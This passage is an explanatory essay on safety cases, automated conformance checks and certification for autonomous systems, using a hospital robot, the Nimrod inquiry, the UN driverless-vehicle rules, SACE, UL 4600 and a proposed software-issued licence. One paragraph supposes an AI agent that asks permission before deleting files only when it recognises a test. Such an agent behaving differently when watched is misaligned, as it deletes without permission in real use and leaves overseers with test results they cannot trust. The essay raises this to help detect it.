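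*MASSC Issue 3*, a British military manual on safety cases for aircraft, applies part of this lesson to documents. An argument can't only show that an aircraft's manuals and operating limits exist. It also needs evidence that people review them regularly and that they match the aircraft as crews actually fly and maintain it.

### Systems that learn, move or recognise a test

The Nimrod changed over decades, but a robot that learns from each day's stops may change every night. The checker will detect the new hash and mark the 1,000 encounters as stale, and the developer can rerun them by morning. But those runs don't cover what the robot will learn during the day. The developer also can't assume that learning will only improve the robot. Littlewood and Strigini warn that even a deliberate repair can introduce a new fault, and that there is no limit to how much worse it might make the system.

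Freezing the software between releases avoids the problem but slows improvement. A compromise is to let the robot learn its routes but keep the stopping controller fixed. This follows Littlewood and Strigini's advice to put safety functions in simple subsystems, as separate as possible from the rest. The developer then has to show that no learned route can override the controller or take the robot outside its operational design domain.

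Moving a system to a new environment can invalidate the evidence even if the software stays the same. A product's reliability is specific to its environment, and in 1993 Littlewood and Strigini knew of no way to convert a reliability figure from one environment to another. If the robot moves to a children's hospital, its clean record with adults is little evidence of how it will respond to a toddler crawling out of a doorway. A new situation can also make a rule wrong. *Towards a framework for certification of reliable autonomous systems* (Fisher, Mascardi and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a car that has to drive briefly on the wrong side of the road. Similarly, a robot that refuses to pass within 30 cm of anyone might block the corridor during a fire, and its log would still show perfect compliance.

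Some systems behave differently during tests, though not necessarily with any intention to deceive. The hospital robot detects testers in reflective vests more easily than nurses in dark uniforms. A software agent has more clues that it is being tested, because its language model may recognise invented names or an unusually tidy set of files. Suppose an agent asks for permission before deleting files only when the task looks like a test. Its failure rate would be zero in tests and high in use, so passing a million tests would be no better evidence of safety than passing ten.

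The developer can make tests more realistic, for instance by building them from real tasks, and can compare the system's behaviour in tests and in use. If the agent asked for permission before 98% of deletions in tests and 71% in its first week of work, somebody should find out why. The tasks may have been different. But this comparison requires releasing the system, so the first users carry some of the risk. Strigini raises the same issue about self-driving cars, where early adoption might save lives later but endanger people on the road now. A hospital can limit the risk from a robot by starting it in one corridor with an attendant who can stop it.

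### The case for checking anyway

Conformance checks can't supply a prediction, but they can cheaply test parts of every assumption behind one:

| Assumption | What a program can check | What people have to judge |
|---|---|---|
| The tests resemble use | Whether the share of wheelchair users in the tests matches the hospital's own count | Which differences between people matter |
| The runs are independent | Whether any seeds repeat, or replays appear as new runs | Whether different-looking encounters test the same thing |
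| The system hasn't changed | Whether build, settings and calibration match | Whether worn tyres matter |
| Somebody would notice a failure | Whether every run has an outcome and the contact sensor was working | Whether "no contact" also means "no harm" |

These checks prevent serious mistakes. A developer who counts replays as new encounters can overstate the evidence by a factor of 3,000, and a program that compares seeds will find the duplicates in seconds.

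A failed check is also more informative than a pass. Suppose 30 of 100 assurance cases are bad, and a checker rejects 15 of those along with two of the 70 good ones. Then 15 of the 17 rejected cases are bad, but so are 15 of the 83 that pass, so a pass lowers the chance that a case is bad only from 30% to 18%. A rejection also comes with a list of what to fix, which the developer gets before any expert has spent a day on the case.

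Saving expert time is probably the strongest reason to automate these checks. The outside review of Google DeepMind's safety case took about four person-months, and some of the faults it listed, such as unfilled placeholders, needed no expertise to find. The Nimrod's advisers could have learned from a count that 40% of the hazards were open. If a program does these checks, reviewers can spend their time asking why H73 is tolerable or watching how patients move along the corridor.

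The summary of the Nimrod inquiry describes the writing of that safety case as essentially a "tickbox" exercise, and a page of green ticks could encourage the same habit. If managers cut the review because the case has passed the checker, the checker has made things worse. A developer can guard against this by running the checks before the review, keeping the reviewers' hours the same, and having the checker print the unanswered questions next to the ticks. For the robot, the report could state that all 1,000 logs are intact and belong to build c41e, and directly below that, that none of the simulated people had a drip stand.

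## Can such a check count towards certification?

A clean checker report doesn't entitle anyone to switch the hospital robot on. Someone with the authority to allow it has to do so, usually after other people have judged the evidence. Four different results are easily confused:

| Result | Question it answers | Who issues it | Example for the robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conformance result | Do the records meet a written list of requirements? | A program or an inspector, often the developer's own | All six required items are present and belong to build c41e |
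| Independent assessment | Does the evidence support the claim? | A reviewer outside the development team | A signed opinion that the field test represents the ward |
| Certificate | Does the product meet a named set of rules? | An approval authority or certification body, or the manufacturer where the law allows it | A document naming the robot model and the rules |
| Permission to operate | May this system run here, for this purpose? | A regulator, a licensing authority or the owner of the site | The hospital's consent for one corridor |

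A system can have one of these without the others. The law firm Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) explains that European Union authorities must test and approve a vehicle before anyone may sell it, while manufacturers in the United States certify their own. Even a certified car may need separate permission. California, for example, requires a company to have a state permit to run cars on public roads without a driver.

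An assessor can use a conformance result as additional evidence, or rely on it instead of doing the same checks by hand. Skipping the manual checks requires more trust in the tool, which is why aviation sets stricter qualification levels for tools that replace other checks.

### The UN rules for automated vehicles

In June 2026, UNECE's vehicle forum approved the first worldwide rules for fully automated driving, in two parallel texts. Regulation No. 185 belongs to an agreement under which countries recognise each other's vehicle approvals, and Global Technical Regulation No. 26 belongs to a separate agreement whose members include the United States.

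A formal notice from the United Nations (2026), dated 30 July, gives member countries six months to object to Regulation No. 185. On that timetable, the regulation can't take effect until the end of January 2027, and it fails if more than a fifth of the countries object. *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (UN News, 2026) reported that the rules would enter into force in about a month, which was too early for this regulation.

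Regulation No. 26 doesn't change any country's law by itself. According to the *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026) from NHTSA, the US vehicle safety regulator, each member is expected to start its own process for adopting all or part of the text, and to explain in writing if it can't. Sidley thinks the United States will almost certainly not copy the text into its regulations. The EU has had its own approval rules for fully automated vehicles since 2022, under *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022).

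The UN texts rely more on the manufacturer's safety management, safety case and monitoring than on tests with a fixed pass mark, as Japan's representative told the forum in March, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), a page on a site that tracks vehicle rules. The first column below follows Sidley's summary of the draft global regulation. The other two columns are an inference about how a program and an assessor could divide the work:

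| The manufacturer must provide | A program could verify | The authority has to judge |
|---|---|---|
| A safety case showing no unreasonable risk | Every hazard has a claim, and every claim ends in evidence | Whether the remaining risk is reasonable |
| A safety management system with internal and external audits | The audit reports exist and are on schedule | Whether staff follow the procedures |
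| A description of the operational design domain, including roads, weather, light and other road users | The tests cover every listed condition | Whether the list matches the places where the car will drive |
| Credible results from simulation, test tracks and real roads | Simulated and measured results agree within a set tolerance | Whether the tolerance is tight enough, and the right cases were compared |
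| Monitoring and reports after release | Each recorded incident has a report | Whether the investigators found the cause |
| A data storage system, protected against manipulation | The files open in the standard format and pass integrity checks | Whether the records explain what happened |

The performance requirements are hard to turn into rules a program can check. One reads "the driving behaviour of the ADS [automated driving system] shall not cause a collision". A program can detect a collision from the sensor data, but somebody has to decide who caused it. The draft also sets no numerical limits on performance. A manufacturer that wants a checkable rule, like the hospital robot's 30 cm rule, has to propose the number and persuade the authority that it is adequate.

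One country's experts may make that judgement about a safety case on behalf of many other countries. When Switzerland asked whether the draft's requirements on the competence of approval authorities would also apply to countries receiving an approval, the United Kingdom replied that they applied only to the authority granting it. A receiving country could still use a conformance check to confirm that its copy of the documents has the same hashes as the copy the granting authority approved.

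Manufacturers and authorities are still working out what evidence will satisfy the rules. On 13 November 2026, the working party behind the rules submitted a guidance document that covers the structure of a safety case and ways to show that a vehicle meets each requirement. Workshops on applying the rules began in October. GlobalAutoRegs lists a paper from Japan about "end-to-end" systems, in which a single AI model does the whole driving task. Japan is concerned that their behaviour is hard to reproduce and that investigators may struggle to find the cause of an accident. It proposes identifying the problems before considering amendments. If those amendments required reproducible runs, a car's replay status could become part of its approval.

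Monitoring after release may suit programs better. The European Commission presented research on indicators that a program could calculate from driving data, using 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes. The distance to the vehicle ahead separated crashes from normal driving with a score of 0.883 (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect). This means the indicator would rank a randomly chosen crash as riskier than a randomly chosen stretch of normal driving about 88% of the time. That is useful for spotting a worsening trend, but a person still has to choose the level that triggers an investigation.

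A new UNECE group also plans to draft requirements for crash recorders in automated vehicles. A checker can verify a log only if the data survive, and the group's proposed remit includes making sure that they survive a fire after a crash.

None of this applies to the hospital robot, because Regulation No. 185 covers only passenger vehicles, goods vehicles and some light four-wheelers, according to GlobalAutoRegs. GlobalAutoRegs' *Regulatory fitness for Automated Driving Systems* (2026) reports that UNECE's expert groups have concluded that delivery robots might need their own category in future, though the groups were probably thinking of robots that travel on pavements rather than in hospitals.

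### What SACE and UL 4600 ask for

The robot's developer could instead use SACE, the York guidance that Hawkins and colleagues wrote for developers and assessors. Assessors can use it to decide what to examine and how to judge whether the work is sufficient. It is only guidance, so following it doesn't produce a licence. Its eight stages contain 31 activities, most of which produce artifacts labelled with letters, such as a model of the operating domain and a separate record of its validation. The word "shall" marks the required elements.

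Some of the argument patterns translate easily into program rules. The design has several levels, from the whole robot down to its subsystems, and each safety requirement must have evidence at its own level, support from requirements at the next level, or both. For a requirement r at level n, a program could check that

evidence(r, n) or supported(r, n + 1).

The requirement that the robot stop within 0.5 metres could be supported by a corridor test or by separate requirements for the detector and the brakes. If it has neither, the program reports a gap. SACE also marks "assurance claim points", places where the author must add an argument for trusting something, such as the list of hazardous scenarios. A program can find a marked point with no argument attached, but an assessor has to decide whether the arguments provided are good.

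The guidance's top claim is that the system is "sufficiently safe", but the most important judgement, what that phrase means, has to be made outside the guidance. Hawkins and colleagues assume that an acceptable definition already exists. They explain that it depends on how people perceive risk, what benefits they will trade it against, and ethical and legal questions. For the robot, the hospital and its regulator would have to settle those questions before anyone could say whether the case met the standard.

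SACE also requires an argument about what happens outside the planned conditions. For the hospital robot, a program could confirm that the case includes a strategy for wet floors, but someone with experience of the ward would have to judge whether stopping in the middle of a wet floor is safer than rolling slowly to the side. SACE covers only work done before deployment, so the developer needs another source of requirements for the monthly brake measurements.

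Version 1.1 of the guidance, dated 27 July 2026, changed the names and descriptions of the artifacts in the final stage, verification, and updated its argument pattern. A checker written for the 2022 version might look for artifacts under their old names. The assurance case should therefore state the version of the guidance as well as the version of the robot.

UL 4600 is a standard for evaluating autonomous products, first issued in 2020 by the American safety organisation UL. It requires a safety case and lists topics the case must address, including machine learning, maintenance and the indicators the developer will monitor in use. Some topics are mandatory, and the developer may depart from others with a recorded reason. The standard also calls for an independent assessment, but it doesn't set a minimum level of driving performance. A program could confirm that every topic has a response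 or a reason for leaving it out, but an assessor has to decide whether a topic marked "not applicable" really doesn't apply.

*Safety Assurance Objectives for Autonomous Systems* (Safety Critical Systems Club, 2022) takes a similar approach and includes a comparison with UL 4600. Users should provide evidence that they have met each objective, or argue that it needs only light treatment in their case. One objective is that the system tolerates inputs inconsistent with its training. The robot's developer might attach a test with drip stands, and a program could confirm that the test belongs to the current build. But "tolerates" could mean that the robot stops, slows down or calls an attendant, and an assessor must decide which is acceptable. The club, a professional network, leaves out details of certification because they differ between industries. It also warns that the objectives are not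 yet "proven through use", although several projects have applied them.

### Logging duties and laws on large AI developers

Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help people identify risks and substantial changes to the system, and monitor it in use. Providers and the organisations using the systems must generally keep the logs they control for at least six months. The Digital Omnibus on AI has since amended the Act, so developers should check the current text for when each duty applies.

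The Act doesn't list exact log fields for most systems, but it does for those that identify people remotely by their faces or other physical features. Their logs must include at least the start and end of each use, the reference database, the input that led to a match, and the people who verified the result. A program can easily check for these four items. In other cases, an assessor first has to decide which events are relevant to risk. If the Act covered the hospital robot, its developer could keep every log for six months and still be unable to tell whether the robot met the 1.5-second rule, because nobody had recorded the detection times.

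Before placing a high-risk system on the market, the provider also has to complete a conformity assessment under the Act. Many providers may do this themselves, so the assessment isn't always independent, but some need an outside organisation known as a notified body.

US state laws on large AI developers concern the company's documents more than individual runs. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires a published safety framework and reports of critical safety incidents within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It will require developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish frameworks and report such incidents within 72 hours, according to a November report in The Paypers, a trade news site. Illinois's SB 315 also takes effect at the start of 2027. The law firm Morrison Foerster describes it as the first state law to require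 annual independent audits of these developers, starting in 2028.

A program could confirm that a framework is online and that a company filed a report within 72 hours of the time entered for the incident. People have to decide whether an event was critical and whether the company entered the right time. An Illinois auditor could use a program to collect the records, but somebody still has to find out whether the staff did what the framework describes.

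### A licence issued by software

*AI Deployment Authorisation* (Saparning, 2026) goes much further and proposes letting software produce the permission itself. Saparning argues that existing frameworks and audits describe an AI system but don't establish whether a hospital may use it for a particular purpose. Conformity assessment under the EU AI Act relies on documents and happens at intervals, so it is hard to know whether a system still complies after an update. Insurers also have no standard record from which to price the risk. A signed certificate that any hospital, insurer or regulator could look up would address all these complaints.

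The procedure would work like this:

1. A policy for each jurisdiction and field, such as health care in the EU, lists the required types of evidence and the minimum amount of each.
2. Software checks that the evidence is present, correctly hashed and consistent. If something is missing, it denies permission or refers the case to a person, depending on the policy.
3. The software scores the system from 0 to 100 on risk (R), alignment with human goals and rules (A), effects on third parties (E), human control (C) and auditability (T).
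4. It compares the scores with the thresholds in the policy and approves, approves with conditions, or denies.
5. If it approves, it issues a signed certificate with an expiry date and a hash of the full record of the decision.
6. An incident, a change to the system or the discovery of false evidence can lead to suspension or revocation, which appears in a public log.

The basic decision rule is

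approve if min(R, A, E, C, T) ≥ τ,

where τ is the threshold. Each score may have its own threshold, and in safety-critical uses the lower end of its confidence interval has to pass too. Suppose the policy for hospital robots requires 80 throughout:

| Dimension | Score | Confidence interval | Passes? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk | 90 | 86–94 | Yes |
| Alignment | 92 | 88–96 | Yes |
| Effects on third parties | 88 | 84–92 | Yes |
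| Human control | 84 | 78–90 | No |
| Auditability | 95 | 93–97 | Yes |

The average is almost 90, but the software denies permission because the true score for control might be as low as 78. Like Liu's rule on mandatory checks, this stops good logs from making up for an unreliable stop button. The developer then tests the button more times, which narrows the interval to 81–87, and gets the certificate even though nobody has tested the robot with a drip stand.

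Adding drip stands to the policy would fix that example, but not other things nobody thought to list. *AI Sandboxes* (Singh, Mahmoud and Murillo, 2026) describes a hypothetical robot arm that passes a large set of simulated tests and then makes unsafe contact in reality, because the simulator used an idealised gripper and a perfectly regular clock. Every file from those tests could still be present and correctly hashed.

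Singh and colleagues also limit a claim to the strength of its weakest necessary evidence, which resembles Saparning's minimum rule, but they start from the claim and ask what evidence it needs. A fixed set of five scores can hide the fact that different claims need different evidence. For example, a missing calibration file might not matter for a claim about the arm's speed, but it could undermine a claim about the force of its grip.

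Saparning expects companies to game the system, and proposes that regulators raise the thresholds when they notice. Higher thresholds would help if the score measured the right thing but the standard was too low. They wouldn't help with the drip stands, because a robot can score 99 on tests that leave them out. Saparning also expects a hash mismatch to expose fake audits, which would work if someone altered the report after hashing it, but not if the auditor invented the results beforehand.

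Even the decision rule needs a careful human reader. Saparning defines risk as the expected probability and severity of harm, yet the rule approves systems with high scores. A high score presumably indicates safety, since elsewhere a falling risk score leads to suspension. But a regulator whose software applied the definition as written would issue signed certificates to dangerous systems rather than safe ones.

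If a certified robot injured a patient, it would be hard to tell who had made the mistake. The developer supplied everything on the list, the regulator set the threshold at 80, another company's software calculated the scores, and the hospital relied on the certificate. Saparning argues that the signed record would help a court decide whether the operator took reasonable care, and it would at least show what each party knew. But it wouldn't show who had judged the robot safe enough for the ward, because perhaps nobody had. One remedy would be to require a named official to sign the decision after reading the software's result, although this would lose some of the speed that makes the proposal attractive.

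Revocation creates a similar problem. Saparning proposes that insurers, regulators and infrastructure operators all be able to withdraw permission, and that suspension be automatic when scores fall too low. A delivery robot can simply stop, but a hospital that loses its patient-triage software mid-shift needs a safe alternative. Someone has to be responsible for providing it and for deciding when the software may resume.

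Saparning reports no trial of the scheme. Under the plan, insurers would adopt it in 2026 and 2027, and regulators would write it into their rules from 2027. Saparning also predicts that the certification layer would earn "economic rents", or profits from being indispensable. Whoever ran it would then have a financial reason to keep applicants happy, a problem similar to the one Saparning complains about now, where companies choose their own auditors.

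### Where a checker's result could count today

The accounts of the UN vehicle rules by Sidley, NHTSA and GlobalAutoRegs mention no authority that accepts a machine-readable safety case or lets a program approve a vehicle. The closest provision is in the draft global regulation, which requires manufacturers to make recorded data available in standard formats through an electronic interface. An authority could therefore use a program to check the recordings, but might still receive the argument about them as a long document.

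US guidance might move in this direction. NHTSA's *Updating and Expanding Guidance on Safe Development and Deployment* announces a replacement for the current 2017 version, to appear in draft one topic at a time. Safety cases and the recording and reporting of data are among the possible topics. The guidance will be voluntary. The public can comment until at least 31 July 2027, so developers of checking tools have time to propose a common format.

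The hospital robot's developer doesn't have to wait for one. It can give the assessor the report, the case, the artifacts, the checker and a list of the checker's rules. The assessor can then rerun the checker on the same files, test it on a few deliberately damaged ones, and add any rule that seems to be missing.
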